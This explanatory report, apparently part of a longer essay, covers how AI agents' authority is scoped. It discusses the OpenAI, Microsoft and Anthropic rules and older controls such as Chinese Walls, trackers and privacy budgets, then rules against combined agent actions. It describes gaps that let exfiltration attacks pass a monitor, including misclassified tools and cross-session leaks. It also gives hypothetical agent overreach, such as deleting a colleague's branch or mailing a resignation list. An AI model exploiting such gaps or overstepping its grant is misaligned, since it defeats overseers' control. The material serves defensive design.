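In one example, a user asks the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete six months of old promotional mail. OpenAI recommends that the model first show the user the list of newsletters and offer to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. The user had asked for the deletion, so the request wasn't silent about it. OpenAI still accepted an extra question because a mistake would be hard to undo and the user hadn't seen which messages would be deleted.

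The October 29, 2026 edition of the Model Spec puts more weight on judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company's models are taking more consequential actions and will need good judgment where their instructions don't address the situation. The Spec's fuller argument, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, is that a model that follows only the letter of its instructions fails in cases nobody fully anticipated, where its abilities are most needed. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. OpenAI's solution is for the model to consider how the person might respond to an overlooked consequence and raise it where appropriate, leaving the decision to the person.

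OpenAI has kept firm limits as well. Clubic describes an example in which the model proposes terms for booking a business trip to London, with a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. It may not exceed those terms even if that would help the user. According to thezvi, the new edition also tells the model not to get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action.

The rule on side effects has moved from the "root" level, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, to the "user" level, where users can explicitly override it. This may change little, because users could already agree to particular side effects as part of the scope.

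Some of the new examples require judgment beyond the literal instruction. In one, a user has authorized the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, but one month the invoice has different bank details. The permission literally covers the payment, but the model must stop and ask, since a changed account is a common sign of fraud. This resembles the Restatement's rule that an agent must take account of circumstances it has notice of. In another example, a user has asked the model to prevent impulsive orders of sweets. If the user later orders a chocolate cake, the model asks once and then obeys. If the user orders cupcakes for a child's class, it doesn't ask, because the original request covered only impulsive orders.

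A model can also act on an assumption and tell the person what it assumed. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of someone comparing job offers. The model may apply a preference the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. This works for advice, which the person reads before acting on it, but a correction would come too late for a message the model has already sent.

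In thezvi's view, the two editions are similar in philosophy and practice, and many of the new examples are too obvious to help much with hard cases. The invoice example supports this criticism, since almost any careful clerk would stop. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model should fail a task rather than break a rule in the code to finish it. Microsoft's absolute constraints come first, then the policies of the business that operates the model, then the user's preferences. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* reports that any violation of the code counts as a failure. Completing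 the task therefore doesn't make up for a violation.

Putting rules above tasks closes a loophole in the default that permits whatever a task requires. When the internal drive failed, Claude could have reasoned that publishing the report on a public site had become necessary. If the operator has a rule against publishing internal files, a model that follows Microsoft's code would leave the report undelivered. Without such a rule, the ordering wouldn't stop the model from publishing it.

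InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes a Microsoft test scenario in which a user stops a partly complete file transfer, and the model should halt without reversing the finished steps on its own. The user hasn't said what to do about those steps, and an instruction to stop doesn't authorize undoing them. A user who wants the copied files removed can still ask for that afterwards, but an unrequested reversal might delete something the user needs.

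Microsoft has not yet used the code in training. It opened a six-week consultation asking where the language is "too loose to evaluate", and plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027, according to the ITPro article *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*.

### Anthropic's rule for auto mode

Anthropic's rule for a silent grant is the strictest of the three. In auto mode, the checking model treats everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. An action isn't authorized just because it relates to the user's goal. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction, and "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them.

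Taken literally, the rule would stop all work, because an agent chooses nearly every detail of what it does. Anthropic avoids this by applying the rule only to some actions. The agent can read files, search, and edit files inside the project without review by the checking model. Exceptions also let it install software packages that the project already lists and upload its work to the branch it is using. These exceptions serve much the same purpose as implied authority in the Restatement, but Anthropic wrote them in advance for one kind of work. It could do so because programming projects resemble each other. A company would have more trouble listing the incidental acts of a general office assistant.

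When the checking model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and instructions to look for a safer way rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the program if no user is present. Any default that depends on asking someone needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers.

### The defaults applied to two requests

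Ten hypothetical acts, five for each of two short requests, show how the defaults differ. A different selection would give different counts.

Suppose a programmer tells an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning their own finished branches, both on their computer and on the team's server. The agent would help by listing all the branches, deleting the finished local ones, and deleting the programmer's finished ones on the server. It would do harm by deleting a local branch that holds the only copy of unfinished work, or a colleague's server branch with a similar name.

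The head of finance asks the office assistant for "a report on last quarter's travel costs" without forbidding it to assess individuals. The assistant could help by converting euros to dollars, saving a draft in a private folder, and noting that 14 trips have no receipts. It could do harm by mailing the resignation list to managers or sending the report to an outside auditor.

The counts are based on two assumptions: the coding agent can see which branches contain unfinished work but not who uses each server branch, and the principals read every question and answer it correctly.

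| Default | Branches: harmful acts let through (of 2) | Branches: useful acts blocked (of 3) | Travel: harmful acts let through (of 2) | Travel: useful acts blocked (of 3) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid what the request doesn't list | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | None |
| Permit what the task requires or normally involves | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Ask about every unlisted act | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Up to 10 |
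| Let the agent judge | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 | Up to the agent |
| Permit what the task involves, but ask before grave acts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Forbidding everything the grant doesn't explicitly allow prevents all the harm, but it also stops the coding agent from listing the branches, because "clean up" doesn't specify any operation. The assistant can total only the claims in dollars, so its report would be wrong unless the assistant notes that it left out the others.

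A default that permits what the task involves works well for the travel report. An ordinary cost report involves neither the resignation list nor the auditor's copy, so the default excludes both without a specific ban. It works less well for the branches, because deleting is a normal part of cleaning up and the agent can't tell the colleague's branch from the programmer's own.

Asking about everything gets a perfect score only because we assume that someone answers every question correctly. People who face ten questions tend to approve without thinking, and a programmer who has gone home can't answer at all. Letting the agent use its own judgment could give the best or the worst result, depending on the model.

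Under the mixed default, the agent asks once, showing the list of server branches before deleting them. This default roughly combines the Restatement's rule with the statute's list of grave acts. Its weakness is that the agent or the checking model has to recognize both a grave act and the words that authorize it. In a small test, Anthropic's checking model still let through 17% of the overeager actions, mostly because it inferred too much from something the user had said.

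Anthropic's own rule would allow the coding agent to list the branches but would block all four deletions, including the two the programmer wanted. The programmer could then authorize those two by name.

An agent can sometimes avoid the question by choosing a reversible version of the act. OpenAI's 2025 edition recommended saving a backup before any irreversible step. A coding agent could keep a copy of each branch for a month, so the colleague would lose a few minutes instead of a week's work. The travel report has no reversible version, because the company can't undo the disclosure once the managers have read the resignation list. Defaults for disclosure therefore need to be stricter than defaults for reversible changes.

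### Predicting the answer

If asking tires people and judging is unreliable, software could instead predict how a particular person would answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this for data sharing in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked participants in a user study whether an agent could access their data in various situations, then trained a model to predict such decisions. People's choices varied with the context, but each person was fairly consistent within one context, and participants often agreed with each other.

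The model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% of those where it had high confidence. Its accuracy was 66.9% for people whose earlier decisions it hadn't been given, and including a handful of those decisions raised this considerably.

Overall accuracy gives equal weight to sharing what the person would have withheld (over-sharing) and withholding what they would have shared. Suppose someone would refuse 30 of 100 requests. A program that always shares would be right 70% of the time but would override every refusal. A program with 85% accuracy makes 15 mistakes, and could override anywhere from none of the refusals to half of them, depending on how many of those mistakes are over-sharing. A company using such predictions should therefore set a limit on over-sharing alone, and accept that the program will have to ask the person more often to stay under it.

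Mistakes also add up over a long task. If each of twenty decisions has a 94.4% chance of being right, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is about 32%.

Even a correct prediction of what the principal wants may not amount to authorization. The best argument that it does is that actual authority under the Restatement already depends on a belief about what the principal wants, and good human assistants routinely act on such beliefs. But the belief must rest on what the principal has communicated. Someone who has approved the same kind of sharing five times has arguably communicated something by doing so. A prediction about someone with no history rests on other people's choices, which can't establish this person's consent.

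OpenAI takes a similar position in the 2026 edition of its Model Spec, which doesn't treat a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has made. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model must also distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference can never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. These rules settle conflicts between an inference and an instruction, but they give less help when there is no instruction.

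A principal can deal with that case by authorizing the agent to act on its predictions of what the principal would approve. The head of finance could write, "Share cost data with department heads when you are confident I would agree, and show me each case on Friday." The assistant would then have express authority to share the data on those terms, and the head of finance would have accepted the risk of mistakes. That permission wouldn't cover sending the data to the auditor, however confident the assistant was, because it is limited to department heads.

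## How have law and institutions written rules about combinations?

Rules about combined actions are older than AI agents. Accountants stop a clerk who adds suppliers to the books from also paying them, and an analyst who has read one oil company's plans may not read its competitor's. In both cases, either act alone is allowed. Six established rules set such limits in different ways, and each requires its enforcer to observe something different.

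| Form | Established rule | What the enforcer must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid a pair | Separation of duties | Who holds, or uses, each of two permissions |
| Forbid by history | The Chinese Wall | Everything a person has already opened |
| Restrict the compiled result | Classification by compilation | The finished compilation, and what its parts already reveal |
| Forbid a use | The ban on identifying patients in a limited data set | What the recipient does with the data |
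| Forbid an intention | The ban on splitting cash transactions | The transactions, and evidence of why someone split them |
| Cap a total | The privacy budget | Every answer given out, and its cost |

### Separation of duties

Someone who can both add suppliers and approve payments can invent a supplier and pay it. Separation of duties gives the two permissions to different people, so neither can commit this fraud alone.

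David Clark and David Wilson brought this accounting rule into computer security in a 1987 paper that compared commercial and military policies. In its basic form, anyone who may create or certify a type of transaction may not also carry it out. In their example, different people authorize a purchase order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorize the payment. The books should then match the goods in the warehouse unless some of those people conspire.

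Accounting software applies the rule through a conflict list, which names pairs of permissions that no account may hold together. Suppose the list pairs "add supplier" with "approve payment", and Dana can already add suppliers. If an administrator tries to give Dana permission to approve payments, the software blocks the change. It checks only the list and Dana's current permissions, so it doesn't have to monitor what Dana does.

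This makes the rule easy to enforce, but it stops Dana from approving a payment even to a supplier that a colleague added ten years ago. A looser version, dynamic separation of duties, would let Dana do both jobs but never for the same supplier, so the software needs a record of who added each supplier. Nash and Poland describe a real commercial policy of this kind that mechanisms based on the US government's security criteria could not implement alone. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions, which separated duties sensibly but failed both those criteria and Clark and Wilson's rules.

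Two clerks who agree to split the money can get around the rule while each stays within their own permissions. The software compares accounts, not people, so a clerk who knows a colleague's password can perform both duties. An office with a single bookkeeper can't separate the duties, so the owner has to check the books afterwards.

### The Chinese Wall

A lawyer who advises American Airlines on product liability might breach its confidence by also advising United Airlines, but could safely advise McDonald's. The example comes from Young's *The Chinese Wall Policy*, lecture notes on a rule that financial firms apply to their analysts.

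Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989) turned the rule into a mathematical model. The model groups files by company, and groups competing companies into "conflict of interest classes", such as one for banks and another for oil companies. An analyst may open a file if they have already opened files on the same company, or if they have opened nothing in that company's class.

A new analyst can therefore open any company's file first. After opening Oil Company-A's file, the analyst can still open Bank-A's, which is in a different class, but the system blocks access to Oil Company-B's. If the analyst had started with Oil Company-B's file, the system would block access to Oil Company-A's instead.

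A fixed list of permissions can't produce this result, because the analyst's choices determine what becomes forbidden. In Brewer and Nash's example, a colleague falls ill, and before managers give the colleague's files to another analyst, they have to know whether that analyst has ever opened a competitor's file. A list of current clearances doesn't record that. They concluded that the best-known military security model could not represent the policy. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, answered them by recasting the policy as a lattice, an ordering of security labels that controls where information may flow.

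Controlling what people read doesn't stop them from passing on information through what they write. Suppose one analyst reads Oil Company-A's file and copies part of it into Bank-A's. A second analyst, who may read about Bank-A and Oil Company-B, can then learn about both oil companies without opening a forbidden file. Brewer and Nash therefore also forbid anyone to write to one company's files while able to read another company's undisguised data. This prevents the leak but is very restrictive, because an analyst who has opened files on Bank-A and Oil Company-A can no longer write to either.

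They also attach the history to the person, not the program. Otherwise an analyst could open Oil Company-A's file in a spreadsheet and Oil Company-B's in another program, and neither program's history would show the conflict.

The policy can leave a firm short of analysts. A firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest class, and even that may be too few. If five analysts cover five competing car makers and all five have opened Oil Company-A's files, none of them may open Oil Company-B's.

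The system records only what an analyst has read on it, so it misses anything learned elsewhere, such as from a competitor's director over lunch. Brewer and Nash let disguised data flow freely, but they assume that readers can't see through the disguise. They also put each company in exactly one class of competitors, but a supermarket chain that sells fuel and runs a bank competes with both oil companies and banks, which don't compete with each other. According to *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, the original proof has a "major flaw", which Lin pointed out in 1989.

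### Classification by compilation

US officials can classify a document even if every fact in it is unclassified. Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows this if the compilation reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the usual standards for classification and that the individual items don't already reveal. NASA's version of the rule, *Compilation* (2013) in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a compilation as "an aggregate of pre-existing unclassified items of information".

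Suppose a naval base publishes its food contracts, a port posts its berth times, and a newsletter announces a party for the families of a submarine's crew. An analyst puts all three in one table, which shows when the submarine will sail. An official may classify the table and leave the contracts, berth times and newsletter unclassified. A much longer table that reveals nothing beyond its separate entries would not qualify for classification.

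To apply the rule, designated officials have to read the finished compilation, work out what it adds to its parts, and judge whether that addition could damage national security. *Executive Order 13526* (2010), as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires these officials to take annual training that covers over-classification and the sanctions for failing to classify information properly.

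An adversary who can find the same items can compile them too, so classifying the table protects only the work of putting it together. That helps if the work is difficult or the items are hard to find. If compiling the table is easy, it's better to classify one of the items from the start, which means going back to a limit on single facts.

Combinations are also harder to check in large collections. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the US Navy told its classifiers to consider compilation when updating their guides, because of the volume of data the Navy stores and transmits. An official can assess one table, but 20 items can form more than a million selections, and nobody can read them all in advance.

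### The ban on identifying patients

Under US health privacy regulations, a hospital may share a "limited data set" for purposes such as research. The hospital removes names and other direct identifiers but may leave in treatment dates, towns and ZIP codes. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Definition of Limited Data Set* says ages can also stay, even in days or hours, and stresses that the data set is still protected health information.

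The recipient must sign a data use agreement. Under 45 CFR 164.514(e), as reproduced in Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, the recipient must promise to "not identify the information or contact the individuals" and must hold any agents who receive the data to the same restrictions. Purpose limitation, a broader related rule in data protection law, ties later uses of personal data to the purpose for which it was collected.

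Removing names isn't enough to make records anonymous. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork recounts how someone identified the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts by linking supposedly anonymous insurance data to the voter register, using the birth dates, sexes and ZIP codes in both. A researcher who receives a limited data set may well have a lawful copy of the voter register, and may have good reason to count patients by ZIP code. The researcher's promise rules out combining the two files to put names to patients.

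The hospital can't detect a violation without knowing what happens on the researcher's computer, and a researcher who looks up one neighbour out of curiosity leaves no trace at the hospital. The regulation doesn't require the hospital to monitor this. A hospital fails to comply only if it knew of a pattern of violations and did not respond properly. According to the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services, the proper response is to take reasonable steps to correct the problem and, if they fail, to stop sharing the data and notify the federal health department. The recipient must report any violation it becomes aware of, so enforcement relies heavily on the people under the ban reporting themselves.

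### The ban on splitting cash transactions

US banks generally have to report cash transactions above $10,000. Someone with $27,000 could avoid a report by depositing $9,000 at each of three banks. *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (31 U.S.C. § 5324) forbids this and related conduct when done "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements".

The Federal Criminal Attorneys' *Title 31 U.S. Code 5324*, a law firm's guide, gives a smaller example. Arnie remodels part of Jack's house for $12,000 in cash. To avoid filing the form that reports large cash payments, Arnie asks for $4,000 on each of three days, and Jack agrees. Prosecutors could charge both of them. If Jack had paid in three parts only because a cash machine limited his withdrawals, the same payments would not break this rule.

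The purpose requirement protects ordinary businesses. Without it, a ban on repeated deposits below $10,000 would cover any shop that banks less than that each evening. But the requirement also means prosecutors have to prove why someone split the money, and the deposits alone may not show it. A run of $9,800 deposits looks suspicious, but a shop might make them because its insurance covers no more than $10,000 in cash. Better evidence would be a message like Arnie's request, or a customer who asks the teller what the reporting limit is and then takes back part of the money.

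What the government must prove has also changed. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed a conviction because prosecutors had not shown that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that the defendant intended to evade a report.

FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* lists penalties of up to five years in prison, or ten if the offence accompanies another federal crime or is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. Convictions seem to be rare. TRAC's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* showed four convictions partway through fiscal year 2026. That could reflect the difficulty of proof, prosecutors' priorities or deterrence, so it doesn't measure how often people split transactions.

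### Statistical queries and the tracker

A statistical database answers questions about groups while keeping each person's record confidential. In *Data Security*, Denning and Denning call the safeguards this requires "inference controls" and distinguish them from access controls and from controls on where data may flow.

An early inference control was to refuse questions about very small groups. The travel grant applies the same idea by merging departments with fewer than five travellers. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed how easily a questioner can get around this early control.

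Their example is an invented college with 12 employees. The database gives totals only for groups of 2 to 10 people. It needs the upper limit because a questioner could otherwise subtract the total for 11 people from the total for all 12. Dodd is the only woman among the computer science professors, so the database refuses to give the total salary of "female computer science professors". These are the college's five women:

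| Name | Department | Position | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |
| Dodd | Computer science | Professor | $15,000 |
| Flynn | Statistics | Professor | $22,000 |
| Irons | Computer science | Student | $3,000 |
| Knapp | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |

The questioner can't see these records and knows only Dodd's sex, department and position. Two permitted questions are enough:

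1. What is the total salary of all women? The answer covers five people and is $90,000.
2. What is the total salary of all women who are not computer science professors? The answer covers four people and is $75,000.

The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. The questioner can confirm that nobody else is included by asking how many people are in each group, since 5 − 4 = 1. The group in the second question is the tracker. Raising the minimum group size from two to four, a third of the staff, would not stop the attack, because both groups would still meet the minimum.

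This tracker works only for Dodd. A general tracker works for anyone in the database, using the formula

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(everyone)

Here q is the total for a group, C is the group that the database won't answer queries about, and T is the tracker. In the college, T can be "men". Men earn $104,000 in all and women $90,000, so everyone together earns $194,000. Men plus female computer science professors earn $119,000. Women plus female computer science professors are just the women, who earn $90,000. The last two totals add up to $209,000, which counts Dodd twice and everyone else once. Subtracting $194,000 leaves $15,000, which is Dodd's salary. To find someone else's salary, the questioner changes C and keeps the same T.

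Denning and colleagues proved that a general tracker exists whenever the records fall into enough distinguishable classes. They concluded that almost all databases have one and that it is usually easy to find. A stricter size limit could make the database useless for statistics without protecting the records.

### Keeping a history of answers

The size limit fails because it applies to each question separately. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton observed in *Secure Databases* (1979) that even the sophisticated access controls of the time had "no notion of a history of information already given out". Keeping such a history proved difficult.

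One approach is to refuse any question whose group overlaps too much with an earlier one. This blocks trackers, but Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, dismissed it as impractical. Ordinary studies need overlapping groups, such as everyone, all men and all women. After releasing the total for everyone, the database would have to refuse most other questions.

A more exact method, the "audit expert", records every total the database has released and everything a questioner could calculate from those totals. It refuses a new question if the answer would reveal one person's exact value. The method may suit small databases, but it doesn't detect when answers allow a close estimate. It also doesn't detect when an answer reveals the total of two people's salaries, which would let either person subtract their own to get the other's.

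Dwork also objects that auditing can require an infeasible amount of computation and that a refusal can itself disclose information. Suppose a database has revealed that the highest salary among three people is $25,000, and someone then asks for the highest salary among the first two. An answer below $25,000 would prove that the third person earns $25,000, so the auditor would refuse to give it. An answer of $25,000 would leave the third salary uncertain, so the auditor would give it. A questioner who knows how the auditor works can therefore learn from a refusal that the third person earns $25,000.

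### Privacy budgets

A privacy budget limits the total that answers can reveal, without trying to recognize dangerous combinations of questions. It relies on differential privacy, a method that adds a random amount to each answer. Dwork defines the guarantee as follows:

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

D and D′ are two databases that differ by one person's record, K is the randomized procedure that produces the answer, and S is any set of possible answers. The probability of an answer in S can change by at most a factor of e^ε when one person joins or leaves the database. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy and less accurate answers.

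The privacy losses from separate answers add up, so according to NIST, releasing one answer with a loss of ε₁ and another with a loss of ε₂ gives a total loss of ε₁ + ε₂. A program can therefore track the total without interpreting the questions. McSherry (2009) built a system on this principle in *Privacy Integrated Queries*. The data's owner gives each analyst an allotment of ε. The system calculates the loss from each question, checks that the analyst has enough left, and subtracts the loss before answering.

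Suppose the college gives the questioner a budget of 1, and the questioner uses 0.5 on each of the two questions about Dodd. If nobody can earn more than $25,000, a standard way to add the noise would change each answer by $25,000 ÷ 0.5 = $50,000 on average. That would hide the $15,000 difference, but it would also make the $90,000 total useless. The same error would hardly matter for a university with 12,000 employees and a payroll of $194 million. So a budget works far better for large groups than for small ones. The questioner can't get around the budget by repeating a question and averaging the answers, because each repetition uses up more of it.

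Someone still has to choose the budget, a choice Dwork calls "a social question". When the budget runs out, the analyst gets no more answers, even if the next question is harmless. Giving each analyst a separate budget doesn't limit what they can learn by sharing answers, because their privacy losses add up too.

Even a perfect privacy budget doesn't prevent every inference about a person. In Dwork's example, someone knows that Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. A database that reveals the average height then reveals Turing's height, even though his record was never in it. Differential privacy limits the added risk of being in the database, but not what people can conclude from general facts. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use the method, according to NIST, although a lack of standards makes it hard to use well.

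### Judgment, liability and slow work

Conflict lists, Chinese Walls and privacy budgets rely mainly on records that software can check. The other three forms rely more on people. Even the rules that software can apply depend on assumptions about whom they govern.

Separation of duties assumes that two clerks have separate interests and that either might refuse to join a fraud. Two agents that run the same model and read the same misleading invoice may make the same mistake without colluding. Giving them different permissions satisfies the conflict list but doesn't provide an independent check.

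The Chinese Wall policy relies on professional liability to deter breaches the system can't detect. Brewer and Nash describe a breach as unprofessional at best and possibly criminal fraud. Analysts who remember a competitor's plans therefore have a strong reason to keep quiet. In some countries, a firm that can show it enforced the policy also has a defence against charges of insider dealing. An AI agent has no career to lose, although its principal may be liable. The rule could be easier to apply to agents in one respect, because a firm can start an agent afresh with no notes from the earlier task, whereas it can't make an analyst forget a file.

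Classification by compilation depends on trained judgment and a manageable number of documents. An agent can assemble new compilations in every session, faster than officials can read them. The ban on identifying patients relies on recipients to understand their promise, fear the consequences of breaking it and report violations. The effort of matching records by hand also discouraged violations. An agent checking two files for duplicates could match their records and identify a patient without anyone noticing.

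The structuring ban is hard to apply to AI agents because it depends on purpose. Suppose a payment of $12,000 fails and an agent sends three payments of $4,000 instead. The pattern looks like Arnie and Jack's, but perhaps nobody meant to avoid a report. A company that wanted to prevent the split payments would need a rule against the pattern itself, whatever its purpose, and that rule would also block some innocent payments.

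Of the rules about combinations, a privacy budget depends least on the questioner's character or speed. Denning and colleagues estimated that someone who knew ten characteristics of a person might need up to 1,024 questions to find a tracker. Asking them would take a person at a keyboard many hours but an agent perhaps a few minutes. The budget would stop both after the same total privacy loss.

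## Why are rules about combined actions hard to write?

A combination rule has to prevent an unwanted result without blocking the useful results of the same steps. Suppose the company revises the travel-report grant so that the office assistant may also mail the finished report to an outside auditor and ask hotels for their standard rates. The company wants one more rule that keeps staff data from leaving the company in any other way and prevents anything like the resignation list.

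### Four drafts of one rule

**Draft 1** restricts the assistant by step, with the rule "After reading a confidential record, send no mail outside the company." Software can apply this easily because it only needs to note the first confidential read and check the address on each later message. The rule stops the assistant from mailing calendars to a stranger. It also blocks the auditor's copy of the report, since the assistant must read the claims to total them. It allows the resignation list because the managers who receive it work inside the company.

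**Draft 2** restricts the recipient: "After reading a confidential record, send outside mail only to the auditor." The auditor now gets the report, but the rule doesn't restrict its content. The note under the table might say that sales costs fell because Ms. Ortiz has been going to medical appointments instead of visiting clients. The rule would then allow the agent to send the auditor an inference from a private calendar.

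**Draft 3** uses data labels: "Mark everything that comes from a staff record, and send marked data only to people who may open that record." *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes a similar rule, which would mark sensitive data when the agent reads them and block any tool call that sends marked data to an unauthorized destination. Draft 3 blocks the remark about Ms. Ortiz, but it also keeps the report from the auditor, because the report's totals come from staff records. Software usually can't tell which parts of a model's input influenced a sentence, so to be safe it marks everything the model writes after reading a calendar, including the question about hotel rates, which contains no staff data.

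Using more than one label helps some agents. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) first used a single yes-or-no mark, which blocked 10 of 12 harmless coding tasks. They then labelled data separately for trustworthiness and sensitivity. A public bug report is untrustworthy but not secret, so an agent that has read one doesn't have to work as if it held a secret. With separate labels, their system blocked none of the 12 tasks and still stopped all 12 of their multi-step attacks. The travel report wouldn't benefit, because its sources are sensitive.

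The company could exempt the finished report from the label, as the original grant does. Security researchers call this declassification. Someone then has to check the report, or the remark about Ms. Ortiz will go out in it along with the totals.

**Draft 4** forbids an outcome: "Give nobody a profile of an individual employee." This rules out the resignation list and the remark, whoever receives them, and allows the report and the hotel question. However, a person or a program has to judge whether a text is a profile. A ranking of named employees clearly is one, but a count of trips per staff number or a list of people whose hotel bills exceeded the limit is harder to classify.

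The judge may also need facts that aren't in the text, such as how many people in a department travelled. *Subjects, Not Authors* raises the same difficulty for shared trade data, where the fields an agent is allowed to read can be enough to identify a small exporter. Draft 4 also doesn't stop the assistant from sending raw calendars to a stranger, because raw calendars aren't a profile.

The table assumes that the assistant has already read the claims and calendars, that the managers may open those records themselves, and that the judge in draft 4 makes no mistakes.

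| Act | Wanted? | Draft 1: step | Draft 2: recipient | Draft 3: label | Draft 4: outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail the report to the auditor | Yes | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Ask a hotel for its rates | Yes | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Mail calendars to a stranger | No | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Mail the resignation list to managers | No | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
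| Mail the auditor a report with the remark about Ms. Ortiz | No | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

### Naming actions at the right level

A rule about combined actions has to name those actions. Muruaga sorts tools into classes such as "read", "write" and "send externally", with exactly one class per tool. A rule can then forbid combining "read" with "send externally", whichever tools the agent uses.

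A rule that relies on tool classes fails if a tool is in the wrong class. In a test with 200 stealthy attacks, 60 succeeded because a classifier had put two kinds of data-exporting tool in the "write" class. An existing rule would have blocked those attacks if the tools had been classified correctly. Broad classes also hide differences between actions. In another test, 12 attacks that added an event to the user's calendar succeeded because the user's own task also involved "writing". A single tool can also perform a combination of actions. For example, a tool that forwards a message reads and sends it in one call, so the session history may show only one action.

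*AgentSpy* (2026) describes actions at the much lower level of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or connect to a network. One of its rules raises an alert when an agent opens a file in the folder for login keys, unless the file is a public key. Another raises an alert when an agent connects to a host that isn't on the task's allow list. An agent that uploads a private key with the program curl triggers both alerts.

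An agent can't easily avoid rules about system calls by switching tools, but those calls reveal little about what an action means. The assistant's software makes much the same calls whether it is mailing the travel report or the resignation list.

The company could choose a middle level and split "read calendar" into "read trips" and "read private appointments". It could also divide "send mail" by type of recipient. Each split makes the rules more exact but creates more possible combinations.

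### Thousands of combinations

Forty action types give 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 pairs and 40 × 39 × 38 ÷ 6 = 9,880 triples. If order matters, there are 59,280 triples. A reviewer who spent one minute on each unordered triple would need about 165 hours. A 41st action type would add 40 pairs and 780 unordered triples.

In practice nobody has to review them all. Muruaga's method starts with the results that a company wants to prevent:

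1. Sort the tools into classes of action.
2. List the prohibited outcomes.
3. Work out the shortest sequence of actions that produces each outcome, and write a rule against it.
4. Check that every outcome on the list has a rule.

For a simulated office with 32 tools, Muruaga used eight classes, which form 28 pairs. The rules prohibit seven of those pairs and eight longer sequences. Across all test settings, prohibiting three to nine pairs was enough. The number of rules depends on how many outcomes the company wants to prevent, not on how many tools it has.

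The check in the last step covers only outcomes that somebody listed, so even a perfect score doesn't account for the ones they forgot. When Muruaga deliberately removed one pair from the rules, the success rate of data-stealing attacks rose from 0% to 39.9%. In a different test, the rules didn't include the pair "read" and "delete", and four attacks that deleted files succeeded.

Muruaga also proves that no permitted sequence can produce a prohibited outcome if the rules forbid at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. But with broad action types, the resignation list needs the same pairs as the travel report, so forbidding any of those pairs would block the report too. Rules about triples have the same problem.

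*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes one tool that queries a database and another that updates projects on GitHub, each harmless on its own. An agent that uses them in that order can move database records to an outside service, so a rule blocks the sequence. Without its combination rules, one version of the system wrongly allowed four of eight multi-step scenarios, although it still judged all 12 single-step scenarios correctly. Running the rules took very few resources. The human work was a larger burden, because people had to define terms, write rules, add exceptions for legitimate uses and check the resulting decisions.

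### Order, time and separate sessions

Muruaga's pair rules forbid certain pairs of actions in the same session, in either order, so an assistant that writes to a hotel can't open the expense claims afterwards. The rules about longer sequences do depend on order. One stops an agent that reads data, writes a copy and then sends the copy internally, which no pair rule would catch.

A rule against "read, then share" would miss a disclosure in which the sharing comes first. The assistant might share an empty document with an outsider, then read the calendar and copy entries into the document. The outsider can see the entries, even though the session history shows no sharing after the reading.

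The company also has to decide how long a restriction lasts. If reading a calendar stops the assistant from writing to anyone outside the company for an hour, the assistant can keep its notes and send them after the hour ends. If the restriction is permanent, an assistant that handles confidential records every day will soon be unable to write to anyone outside. It makes more sense to lift the restriction when the assistant no longer has the data, for instance when the company restarts it without its notes. But then the company has to know every place where the assistant keeps notes.

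Muruaga's session history resets with each new session. In one test, the system allowed an agent to read data in one session and send it in the next. Muruaga acknowledges this limitation.

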